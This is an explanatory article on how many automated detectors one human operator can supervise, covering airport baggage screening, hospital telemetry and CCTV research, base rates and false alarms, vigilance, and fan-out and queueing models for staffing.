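# How many automated detectors can one operator supervise, and do confidence signals raise the limit?

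## What does an operator of automated detectors do?

An automated detector is software that examines a stream of material and classifies what is in it as a target or harmless. Hospitals use detectors to find dangerous rhythms in patients' heart traces and tumours in scans. Airports use them on X-ray images of luggage, and security centres and armed forces use them on camera footage. In most of these places, the software raises an alert and a person, the operator, decides what to do about it.

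One more copy of a program costs far less than one more trained person, so organisations have a strong incentive to give each operator more detectors. At some point the operator begins to miss threats, answer late or approve alerts without looking at them. That point depends on details of the job that a headcount doesn't capture, and it may also depend on what the alerts contain. An alert could include an estimate of how likely it is to be right, which in principle would help the operator decide which alerts to spend time on.

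### One bag, from scanner to search

Cabin baggage screening is a concrete example of the job, and researchers have tested the people who do it. An X-ray machine, the sensor, takes images of a bag from two or more angles. Detection software uses them to compute a score, which is higher the more closely something in the bag resembles an explosive. If the score is above a threshold set beforehand by the manufacturer or the authorities, the software produces an alert, a red frame around the suspect area on the screener's monitor; otherwise there is no alert. The screener then looks at the image and decides whether the bag may go.

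In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners from one international airport on a simulation of this job. The screeners had 15 seconds for each image, a limit many airports apply. They clicked "OK", or marked a suspicious object and clicked "NOT OK". At a real checkpoint, a colleague then tests the "NOT OK" bag for traces of explosive or opens it. Detectors in this kind of lane flag 75–90% of bombs and 6–20% of bags without a bomb.

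Red frames mark only possible explosives, but the screener must also find guns and knives. When the simulated detector framed a harmless area in a bag that had a knife elsewhere, screeners missed more knives, with a difference of about 8 percentage points between the groups. So even when the operator has the whole image on the screen, an alert adds information but also draws attention away from the rest of the image.

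### Watching, answering alerts and clearing a queue

The screener in this lane looks at every bag, whether or not the software has flagged it. This is watching raw feeds, as a guard does with a wall of monitors. A feed is one stream of material, such as a camera, a heart trace or an X-ray lane. The operator's workload depends on how much material there is to look at, and the operator has a chance to catch what the detector missed. Huegli and colleagues set their detector to find 75% of the bombs, and screeners working with it found between 90% and 93%.

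Many operators do other work and check a detector only when it raises an alarm. A nurse, for example, looks after patients and turns to a heart monitor when its alarm sounds. Experimenters imitate this arrangement by giving participants two tasks at once. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), students steered a simulated swarm of drones while a detector checked the drones' photographs for people. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) explains the appeal of the arrangement: if automation takes over *n* tasks, one person and the machines can together complete *n* + 1. But each alert interrupts the operator's other work, even if it is a false alarm that the operator correctly dismisses.

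Officers who screen checked baggage work from a referral queue. At Long Beach Airport in California, according to TSA, the agency that screens luggage in the United States, scanning software clears most bags without an officer. If the software finds a possible threat, it sends the image to an officer in another room, who either clears the bag or orders a physical search. The trade magazine Airport Improvement (2026) reports that with a new system at Punta Gorda Airport in Florida, nearly 95% of bags need no further screening and staff touch fewer than 1%. Out of 1,000 bags, roughly 50 images reach an officer and fewer than 10 bags reach a search table. Nobody looks at the other 950 or so, so an officer has no chance to find a bomb that the software misses in one of them.

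An operator can move from one arrangement to another without changing employer. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025), from the United Nations' aviation agency, advises airports to review the screener's job when software begins to clear hold bags without a screener viewing the images. Cabin baggage screening has begun to change in a similar way. In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that a prohibited-items detector from Smiths Detection had received European certification for "alarm-only" screening, in which operators view only the images with an alert. By late July, the equipment list of ECAC (2026), the European Civil Aviation Conference, included such software from two developers. Two cabin screeners may therefore do quite different work, and a limit found for one may not apply to the other.

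### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

The terms for a detector's results come from signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on noisy evidence. When a target is present, an alert is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. When no target is present, an alert is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of targets that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a target that do.

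Both rates depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets and also flags more harmless cases. What the threshold cannot change is the detector's sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how far apart the scores of targets and harmless cases lie:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of 0 is no better than guessing, and Schuler puts near-perfect performance at about 5. Developers need a better sensor or a better algorithm to raise *d′*.

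The operator, though, sees neither rate directly. The operator sees an alert and wants to know whether it is true, and the answer depends on a further number, the *base rate*, which is how often a target is present among all the cases. Du and colleagues give an example from an airport. A detector flags 95% of threats and stays silent on 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. An alarm goes off. The tempting answer is that it is 95% likely to be real. Counted out over 10,000 bags, the example looks like this:

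| | Threat | No threat | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| All bags | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alerts, 95 are true, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

P(threat | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

This share of alerts that are true is the *positive predictive value*. The *negative predictive value* is the share of silences that are correct, here 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. The detector's overall reliability, the share of all its judgements that are correct, is 95%, yet about five of every six alerts are false. Harmless bags are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many more false alerts than true ones.

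Conversely, an operator could reasonably trust an alert from a much weaker detector more than one from the airport detector. Schuler works through an example with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which give a *d′* of about 1.1, against the airport detector's 3.3. Because targets are present in 40 of the example's 100 cases, 57% of its alerts are true.

Can a stricter threshold rescue the airport detector? Only in part. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, the same *d′* allows these settings, among others:

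| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 10,000 bags | Threats missed | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1% | 182 | 17 | 46% |
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 5 | 16% |
| 99% | 17% | 1,759 | 1 | 6% |

With the strict setting, the operator gets two-thirds fewer alerts, but the detector misses more than three times as many threats. Where a miss could destroy an aircraft, those who set the threshold will usually prefer more false alarms, which the operator then has to deal with.

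To skip false alarms, the officer needs some visible difference between alerts, and a *binary alarm*, which is either on or off, looks the same whether it is true or false. Du and colleagues therefore cannot be quite right when they infer from the 16% that, if one ignores the cost of a missed threat, the officer need check only 16 alarms in 100 and can spend the remaining time on other tasks. *Graded alerts* (researchers usually call them likelihood alarms) do differ visibly, because they have several levels, such as "caution" and "warning", that correspond to different chances of a real target.

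The usefulness of graded alerts depends on their *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. When a calibrated detector marks alerts 80%, it is right about 80% of them. Calibration is separate from sensitivity. A program that printed "1%" on every bag in the airport example would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish one bag from another. A detector with an excellent *d′* would still be badly overconfident if it printed "95%" on each of its 590 alerts. A change in the base rate can spoil calibration even if the software and the scanner stay the same.

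The base rate is much lower on the job than in the laboratory. TSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) reports 6,678 firearms intercepted among more than 2 billion carry-on items, or about one in 300,000. The true rate is somewhat higher, because this count leaves out any guns that officers missed. At one in 300,000, the detector in the example would produce nearly 16,000 alerts for each gun it found. Airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and raises the rate that screeners experience to about 2–4%. One reason for doing so, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, is that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of threats.

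Experiments include a higher share of targets than operators see at a checkpoint, because they need enough targets for their statistics. In the 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues, 12% of images contained a bomb, and 48 of the detector's 80 alerts were correct. If only 1% of images contained a bomb, about one in ten of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Laboratory operators therefore often work with alerts that are more likely to be correct than those at a checkpoint, which matters when interpreting their behaviour.

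### Acting on alerts, relying on silence, checking

Researchers describe what an operator does as *compliance*, acting when an alert sounds, and *reliance*, not acting when none does. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measured both in professional screeners who searched for bombs hidden inside electronic devices. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs. When the devices lay in separate trays, screeners ignored 42% of the true alerts and missed 60% of the bombs that the detector had not flagged. When the devices stayed inside packed bags, they ignored 54% and missed 82%. Screener and detector together thus found about half the bombs in trays and some 40% of those in bags, fewer than the 75% that the detector flagged. The screeners contributed by dismissing most false alarms, acting on only 13% of them in the trays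 and 8% in the bags.

Compliance alone is a poor measure of how well an operator is doing. With the 95% detector, an operator who investigated every alert and never erred would act on 16% of them. One who acted on every alert would have 100% compliance but contribute nothing. Only the first operator is *cross-checking*, which means looking at the raw material before accepting or rejecting the detector's judgement. How much work this takes depends on the job. A cabin screener already has the image open, while a nurse may have to walk to another room. Schuler points out that the decision to check always takes extra time and effort.

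An operator can have full authority and still have little effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to calculate how much of an outcome is due to the person rather than the machine. In their analysis of weapon systems, the person's share was often low, even where the design left major functions to people. This result comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that the person knows exactly how good the machine is.

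### What degraded oversight looks like, and why ratios mislead

Oversight has degraded when the operator misses more targets, responds too late or accepts the machine's output without checking it. To count misses, an organisation needs targets it already knows are there, which projected threat images provide. Response times come from the system's log, but a slow response can reflect care. In the 2022 experiment, screeners took longer over packed bags because the images were harder, as a conscientious person would. Unchecked acceptance is the hardest to observe. Du and colleagues could log each time a student switched to the photographs, but in a cabin lane the image is always on the screen, so the log doesn't show whether a screener examined it carefully or only glanced at the red frame. ICAO lists overreliance on that frame among the risks that screeners' training should cover.

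The number of feeds per person does not predict any of this by itself. A checked-baggage scanner of the Long Beach type can process 600 bags an hour. If one officer sees only the flagged images, the 95% detector sends that officer about 35 images an hour, with threats still in 1% of bags. Reviewing them takes nine minutes at 15 seconds each, or 35 minutes at a minute each. If the authorities lower the threshold until the detector catches 99% of threats, the officer receives about 105 images an hour. At a minute each, that is 105 minutes of work every hour for an officer who still supervises only one machine.

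The time allowed for each decision matters as well as the total. At Punta Gorda, the designers built a second diversion point into the conveyor to give officers another chance to clear a suspicious bag remotely before it goes to a manual search. A nurse gets no second chance to respond to an alarm for a stopped heart, and can respond too late even on an otherwise quiet shift if another patient needs help at that moment.

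## How many feeds can one person watch unaided?

Guidelines for camera surveillance usually set the limit at 16 pictures per person, or nine if there is a lot of movement. For hospital heart monitors, the commonly quoted limit is 40 patients. These numbers come from a handful of experiments, and they seem much less firm given how those experiments were done.

### Nine pictures, sixteen pictures

In 1973 Tickner and Poulton had people watch live-style pictures from several prison cameras at once and report suspicious events. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) reports that the participants detected 83% of events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with 16. Wallace and colleagues (1997) ran a similar study with town-centre scenes and also found that people detected less as the number of scenes increased.

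So in the prison experiment the step from four pictures to nine cost nothing that anyone could measure, while the step from nine to 16 more than doubled the misses. To see what this means for an employer, suppose that a site has 144 cameras, that the prison results apply there, and that 100 incidents occur:

| Pictures per operator | Operators needed | Incidents detected | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
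| 4 | 36 | 83 | 17 |
| 9 | 16 | 84 | 16 |
| 16 | 9 | 64 | 36 |

Nobody would choose the first row, but an employer could reasonably choose either of the other two. An operator with 16 pictures catches about a third more incidents than one with nine, because they have more cameras to watch. An employer would therefore pick 16 to catch more incidents per salary, or nine to miss fewer. The better choice depends on what a missed incident costs, so the experiment can't settle it.

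The guideline comes mainly from Wood and Clarke (2006), who ran field experiments on road traffic and railways in Britain. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) summarises their advice, which has three parts. People tend to repeat only the first two, which say that for general surveillance an operator should have at most nine pictures if they show considerable movement, and at most 16 if they show little. The third says that an operator who has to detect targets reliably should concentrate on a single active monitor, with the others blank until an alarm or event switches them on. The limit of 16 was therefore not meant for a guard who must not miss an intruder. Sixteen pictures was also the largest display in the prison experiment, and participants using it missed more than a third of the events.

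In interviews by Wallace and Diffley (1998), half of the operators felt comfortable with up to four screens, and 82% felt confident with no more than 16. These are the operators' opinions of their own performance, and people tend to overestimate how well they notice changes in a scene.

Schreibers and colleagues reviewed about 40 recent publications on the ergonomics of camera systems and were disappointed. Most of the literature settles on a maximum of 16 feeds, but all of the work concerned analogue equipment, and many of the experimental reports omit screen size, picture size or viewing distance. These omissions matter because a small target in a small picture is hard to see however few pictures there are. In one trial from the review, ten traffic operators looked for an object on the hard shoulder of a road. They found it more reliably, though somewhat more slowly, when they checked one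 picture at a time than when four shared the screen. Watching four pictures at once, which was easy in the prison, apparently made the traffic operators less reliable.

### What operators do with too many cameras

Control rooms pay little attention to the limit. Stainer and colleagues report that when Gill and Spriggs surveyed 11 control rooms in Britain, each operator was responsible for between 27 and 520 cameras, with up to 175 feeds displayed at once. Every room therefore exceeded 16 cameras per operator, though the guideline is for pictures displayed together, not cameras assigned. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone could usefully watch 520 cameras, even with most of them not displayed. Video technicians who watch hospital patients at risk of falling have lighter loads, between 6 and 15 patients at a time in the studies that *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*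 covers.

Operators with too many cameras change how they work. Gill and colleagues observed that operators with more than about 100 views stopped searching and waited for a prompt, such as a radio call. At another site, three operators, or two at night, shared 1,100 camera views. They looked at each one briefly and switched often. After spotting an incident and calling the police, they moved on to other cameras instead of following it until the police arrived, because the rest would otherwise have gone unwatched for too long.

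Stainer and colleagues put eye trackers on two police operators in Dundee, who shared about 100 cameras and a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a "spot monitor", a desk screen showing one chosen camera. The researchers recorded 15 minutes in each of three shifts. In every session, both operators spent more than 90% of their time on the spot monitor, and the more experienced one did not look at the wall at all in two of the three sessions. Although each operator was nominally watching 50 or more feeds, they mostly watched one at a time and chose which one to watch.

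There were only two operators, and one had trained the other, so this may be a local habit. But it does suggest why operators miss more when they have more cameras. Suppose an operator looks at each camera in turn for 10 seconds, and a fight lasts one minute. With four cameras, a full round takes 40 seconds, so the operator will see some of the fight. The chance falls to 78% with nine cameras, 44% with 16 and 14% with 50, because the gaps between looks get longer, even though the operator's eyesight and concentration are unchanged. Ten seconds is also a quick look. The slower of the two Dundee operators averaged over 35 seconds on each scene, and at that rate a round of 50 cameras would take nearly half an hour.

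Real operators do better than this because they don't check the cameras in order. The two in Dundee watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in the morning. An operator who knows the area can ignore most of the cameras most of the time and miss little, provided that trouble occurs in the usual places. But that operator has almost no chance of noticing something unexpected in a place where nothing ever happens. The role of local knowledge is also a reason to be careful with the laboratory figures. A volunteer who has never seen the prison cannot know which corridor to watch, and a burglar who has studied the site may know which cameras the guard neglects.

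### Forty-eight heart traces

In hospital telemetry, radio transmitters send patients' heart traces to a central station. A technician or nurse there, called the monitor watcher, watches dozens of traces and telephones the ward if something is wrong. Researchers have studied this job in a randomised trial. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded it with a small grant, and the applicants hoped the results would help develop evidence-based standards.

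Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, recruited 42 telemetry technicians and nurses from cardiac units. Each monitored 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for one four-hour session and had to document events and report them by phone, as they would at work. Most of the traces were recordings from real patients. One further patient was simulated and at some point went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The researchers measured how long each participant took to report it.

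Response times rose with the number of patients, and the increase was statistically significant. Participants monitoring 48 patients missed the researchers' goal of responding in less than 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any other load. Recognition of less critical events also declined.

Other authors have drawn a limit from these results. Ruppel and Funk (2017), in *Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue*, write that recognition of serious arrhythmias was significantly delayed when watchers had more than 40 patients, and *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2017) gives the same reading. This summary is understandable, but it treats one of the two results as a threshold and leaves out the other. If response times rise as patients are added, a watcher with 40 patients is already slower than one with 16.

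A sudden jump in failures at 48 patients can occur even if performance declines steadily. Suppose, for illustration, that the average response time is 10 seconds with 16 patients and rises by 2 seconds with each additional 8 patients, reaching 18 seconds with 48. Suppose also that individual times are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. Then the share of watchers who take longer than 20 seconds is practically zero with 16 or 24 patients, 2% with 32, 9% with 40 and 25% with 48. The average response time rises in a straight line, and the jump appears only because failure is defined by a fixed limit of 20 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds, the jump would have come earlier.

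The trial was also too small to locate any threshold. Its 42 participants were split across five loads, or about eight per load, and each faced one cardiac arrest, so a single slow participant changes a group's failure rate by about 12 percentage points. A trial this size can show that performance is worse at 48 patients than at lighter loads, but it could easily miss a moderate difference between 24 and 40. The lack of a significant difference there is therefore weak evidence that 40 is safe.

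Telemetry watchers are also not really unaided, because hospital monitors analyse the heart rhythm and sound an alarm when they detect ventricular fibrillation. To the extent that the participants had such alarms, the trial measured how quickly they noticed an alarm, checked the trace and picked up the phone while other patients needed attention. That is presumably easier than spotting a deadly rhythm among 48 silent traces, so the number 40 can't be assumed to hold for a person who has to find the rhythm by eye.

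A newer simulation gives some idea of how much sound matters. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 12 technicians watched 36 patients' traces on three screens for an hour. They recognised urgent alerts, which were both audible and visible, in 9 seconds, and the two middle grades of audible alert in 35 and 39 seconds. Advisory alerts, which appeared on the screen without a sound, took them 13 minutes. Some of that gap reflects the advisories' lower priority, but 13 minutes suggests that the technicians often had not seen them.

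Overall, these technicians responded correctly only 52% of the time. Their *d′* was 0.477, slightly better than guessing, and they were reluctant to respond. They were watching 36 patients, which the limit of 40 would allow. Sanghavi and colleagues tested no lighter load, so we don't know whether the same people would have done better with 16 patients; perhaps the alerts were hard to judge. The technicians were quickest and most accurate with urgent alerts, so a hospital that checks only whether they catch cardiac arrests could conclude that they are coping while they miss many other alerts.

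### Attention over a long watch

People miss things even on a single feed, partly because they have to watch for a long time. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols overlooked echoes. In his test, a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second, and occasionally made a double step. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

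Psychologists call this fall in performance the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth prevented it by alternating half-hours of watching and rest, and temporarily reversed it with a telephone call asking the volunteer to do better.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One account is that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replace them. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, compare these resources to fuel, which takes a car less far at high speed. Speed stands for the *event rate*, which is how often something new appears that the watcher has to consider, whether or not it is a target. A rival account is that the task is so undemanding that the watcher gets bored and their mind wanders. A third, the resource-control theory of Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), combines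 elements of both. In this theory, the supply of attention stays the same, but the effort to keep it on the task weakens over time, so more of it goes to daydreaming.

The accounts lead to different advice. A second camera raises the event rate, which makes matters worse if watching exhausts people but might help if it bores them. Researchers also disagree about what declines. A watcher who reports fewer targets after an hour may have become worse at telling targets from harmless events (a loss of *d′*). Or the watcher may have learnt that targets are uncommon and now demands stronger evidence before pressing the key. In that case, false alarms should fall too, and rest breaks would not fix the problem.

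It is unclear whether the decrement occurs at work. Critics of vigilance research have long complained that watching a pointer on a blank dial resembles no real job. Operators talk to colleagues, answer the phone and move cameras, any of which might restore their performance as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. More realistic experiments have given mixed results. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose work Schreibers and colleagues review, showed people videos of a hand reaching for an object, such as a knife or a hairdryer, and asked them to detect the rare threatening actions. Detection declined over time, and the participants found the task increasingly demanding.

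Guidetti and colleagues tested two versions of a simulated security console for computer networks, spread over three monitors. Performance improved over time when they kept the task at its greatest difficulty throughout, but fell when they raised the difficulty step by step from its lowest level. Neither version isolates the effect of time. In the first, people were probably still learning the task. In the second, the later part was harder, so even a fresh participant might have done worse on it.

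The telemetry technicians in the 2025 simulation showed no significant change in sensitivity over their hour either, although their workload ratings rose from 38 to 64 out of 100. With 12 people, only a large decline would have been detectable, and their sensitivity was so low on average that it could hardly have fallen much further. An hour is also much shorter than a typical shift. Ruppel and Funk note that monitor watchers often work 12-hour shifts, and that as of 2017 nobody had reported any research on how alert they remain.

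Advice on breaks comes as much from practical trials as from theory. Wood and Clarke found that camera operators stay more attentive if they work in 20-minute blocks with 5-minute rests. At level crossings, where the operator must check that the track is clear, they recommend keeping each inspection under 5 minutes. Some sources they cite allow up to 3 hours of continuous general surveillance and 6 hours a day in total. Like their advice on pictures, these limits demand less of the operator when a miss matters more.

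### Rare targets

The second reason people miss things on a single feed is that targets rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the base rate.

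Two changes in behaviour seem to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before reporting a target. The second change makes sense for someone trying to make as few errors as possible, because most suspicious shapes are harmless when weapons are rare. But a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

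Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought the effect might be largely an artefact of the laboratory. Volunteers who press "no" hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm, and some misses may be slips of the finger that they notice at once. When people could correct their last answer, the effect almost disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder, more luggage-like images, and many of the misses remained even though people could correct themselves. Such slips seem to explain much of the effect in easy searches but rather little of it in difficult ones.

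Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. Because they were new to the job, the result doesn't show whether experience would make a difference. There is better evidence on that from radiology. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same set in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

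This effect almost certainly raised detection rates in the experiments on the number of feeds. Volunteers watching prison pictures expect incidents, and incidents occur. In the telemetry trial, every session included a cardiac arrest. A guard who has 16 quiet cameras and has seen no intruder for a year will probably miss more than the 36% of events that Tickner and Poulton's participants missed. Nobody can estimate how much more from the laboratory curve, because it stops at one target in a hundred and real weapons at checkpoints are thousands of times rarer.

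The screeners' evaluation did point to a partial remedy. The screeners spent a period checking bags, half of which contained a threat, and got immediate feedback on their answers. When they went back to bags with few threats, they detected more of the threats than they had at the start. The projected threat images at checkpoints work on a similar principle.

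## How is the number of detectors per operator calculated?

Time is the main limit for operators who only answer alerts, and it is much easier to calculate with than attention, which limits people who watch raw feeds. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise, and queueing theory gives another way to calculate how many alerts one person can handle. The two methods look different but give almost the same number, which planners need to reduce substantially before using it to plan a shift.

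### Fan-out

*Fan-out* (FO) is the number of robots that one person can control at once. Olsen, Goodrich and Wood worked out the usual formula in the early 2000s from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose a robot runs for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Each cycle lasts 10 minutes and takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time, which leaves 8 minutes for other robots. At 2 minutes each, that is enough for four more, so the operator can manage five:

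FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 8 / 2 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes. Groups of eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots, and the researchers counted how many robots were moving at any moment. The average was 1.5 when the robots stopped at obstacles and 5.1 when they could plan a route around nearby ones. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the robots that could plan averaged 9.1. The controls were the same each time, so the operator's capacity in this experiment depended largely on the robots and the maze.

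People also leave a robot alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by running robots without an operator, and their estimates were much too high. Users turned robots around before the robots reached a dead end, and gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. An employer who calculates staffing from what a machine can do alone will probably overestimate neglect time in the same way.

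### Why waiting lowers the estimate

The operator in the example can manage five robots only if the robots need attention in perfectly timed turns. According to Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, this requires that no robot ever has to queue, that the operator is never idle while a robot needs help, and that the operator always attends to the right one. They conclude that these conditions cannot hold.

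Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 2 minutes before the operator gets to it, the estimate falls from five to 8 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

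To measure how much waiting occurs, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves. The operator changed their routes when something unexpected happened and, in all but the most automated version, also armed and fired the weapons. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, counting the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% even in the most automated version, and by up to 67% in the others.

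Most of the waiting went unnoticed, 63% of it in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. One version of the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule. It was meant to reduce workload, but the operators who had it spent so much time adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

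The corrected formula counts the time one drone waits while the operator helps another as work, even though the wait takes none of the operator's time. This is best understood as a penalty for letting drones wait. Waiting times also grow with the number of drones, so someone has to measure them in a team of a given size before using the formula to calculate what size the team should be.

The size of the penalty should depend on what is waiting. A suitcase can sit on a conveyor and a drone can circle, so a delay reduces throughput by some amount, which an airport can weigh against salaries. A cardiac arrest, or an intruder who will be through the door in half a minute, needs an immediate response. In these cases, the average delay matters much less than the chance that the operator is busy when the alert arrives.

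### A staffing estimate for alerts

For detectors, the natural starting point is *utilisation*, the share of the operator's time that work takes up. If alerts are the only work, then:

utilisation = number of detectors × alerts per detector per hour × handling time in hours

Take a feed with 200 items an hour, of which 0.1% are targets, and a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Each hour brings:

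- true alerts: 200 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.19
- false alerts: 200 × 0.999 × 0.02 = 4.00

Each feed produces about 4.2 alerts an hour. If the operator spends a minute on each alert, one feed takes up 4.2 minutes an hour, or 7% of the operator's time. At a target utilisation of 70%, the operator has 42 minutes an hour for alerts, enough for 10 feeds.

Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces the feed's output to 2.2 alerts an hour, so the same operator can serve 19 feeds. Improving the hit rate from 95% to 100% adds only one alert every hundred hours and leaves the staffing unchanged. Because nearly all the alerts are false, the number of feeds one operator can serve depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate and the handling time.

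Fan-out gives a similar answer for the same feed. An alert arrives every 14.3 minutes on average and takes one minute to handle, which leaves 13.3 minutes of neglect time, so the fan-out is 13.3 / 1 + 1 = 14.3 feeds. Fan-out is the number of feeds at 100% utilisation, and the 70% rule reduces that number by 30%.

Why leave 18 minutes of every hour unused? Ten feeds produce about 42 alerts an hour, or one every 86 seconds. If they came exactly 86 seconds apart and each took exactly 60 seconds, no alert would ever wait. Real alerts come irregularly, and some arrive while the operator is still dealing with the last one. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one server, random arrivals and random handling times. In this model the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is:

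mean wait = mean handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

For the feeds in the example, with a mean handling time of one minute, this gives:

| Utilisation | Feeds per operator | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 | 1.0 min | 4% |
| 70% | 10.0 | 2.3 min | 16% |
| 80% | 11.5 | 4.0 min | 29% |
| 90% | 12.9 | 9.0 min | 55% |
| 95% | 13.6 | 19.0 min | 74% |

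Going from 10 feeds to 13 increases the operator's work by 30% and makes the average alert wait about four times as long. The fan-out formula leads to 100% utilisation, at which the queue grows without limit.

An operator can supervise far fewer feeds when alerts can't wait. In this model, the chance that the operator is busy when an alert arrives equals the utilisation, so at 70% utilisation, 70% of alerts wait at least briefly. If a hospital wanted 95% of alerts to get immediate attention, it would have to keep utilisation at 5%. A single feed in the example already uses 7%, so one operator couldn't serve even one feed to that standard. The solution is to let urgent alerts interrupt other work, which operators can do only if those alerts look or sound different from the rest.

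Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. If two operators share 20 feeds and whoever is free takes the next alert, the mean wait drops to about one minute, from 2.3 minutes when each has 10 feeds of their own, while utilisation stays at 70%. A fixed number of feeds per operator is therefore not quite the right limit, because the wait also depends on whether operators share a queue.

### Where the 70% limit comes from

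Cummings and Mitchell write that several studies have shown that performance degrades significantly above 70% utilisation. They cite a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, a 1983 book on engineering models of human-machine interaction, and an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. Participants in that experiment redirected simulated missiles in flight and did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

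That is rather weak evidence for a number that planners can apply to any job. An experiment with three loads can show that performance fell somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but not that the fall comes at 70% rather than 60% or 80%. Air traffic and missile tasks are also quite different from screening luggage or monitoring heart traces.

Utilisation is also hard to measure. It includes perceiving and thinking as well as acting, but software that logs mouse clicks can't record thought. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from the cursor when someone was working on a particular drone, but not how long that person had spent remembering what the drone was supposed to be doing. An operator whose log shows 70% utilisation may be busy for much more of the time.

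In the queueing model, the wait rises smoothly and gets steep somewhere around 70%, so the model doesn't give a reason to choose exactly 70% either. The figure is a sensible margin for a first estimate, but an organisation that has measured its own waiting times and error rates should use those instead.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations take a more direct approach and limit the number of alarms per operator. The main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), both standards are aligned with the guide. They are not identical, though, as a comparison in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation*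 (2021) shows:

| Measure, per operator | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | about 1 (about 2 is sub-optimal) | the same |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or so | fewer than 5 | fewer than 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | none listed |

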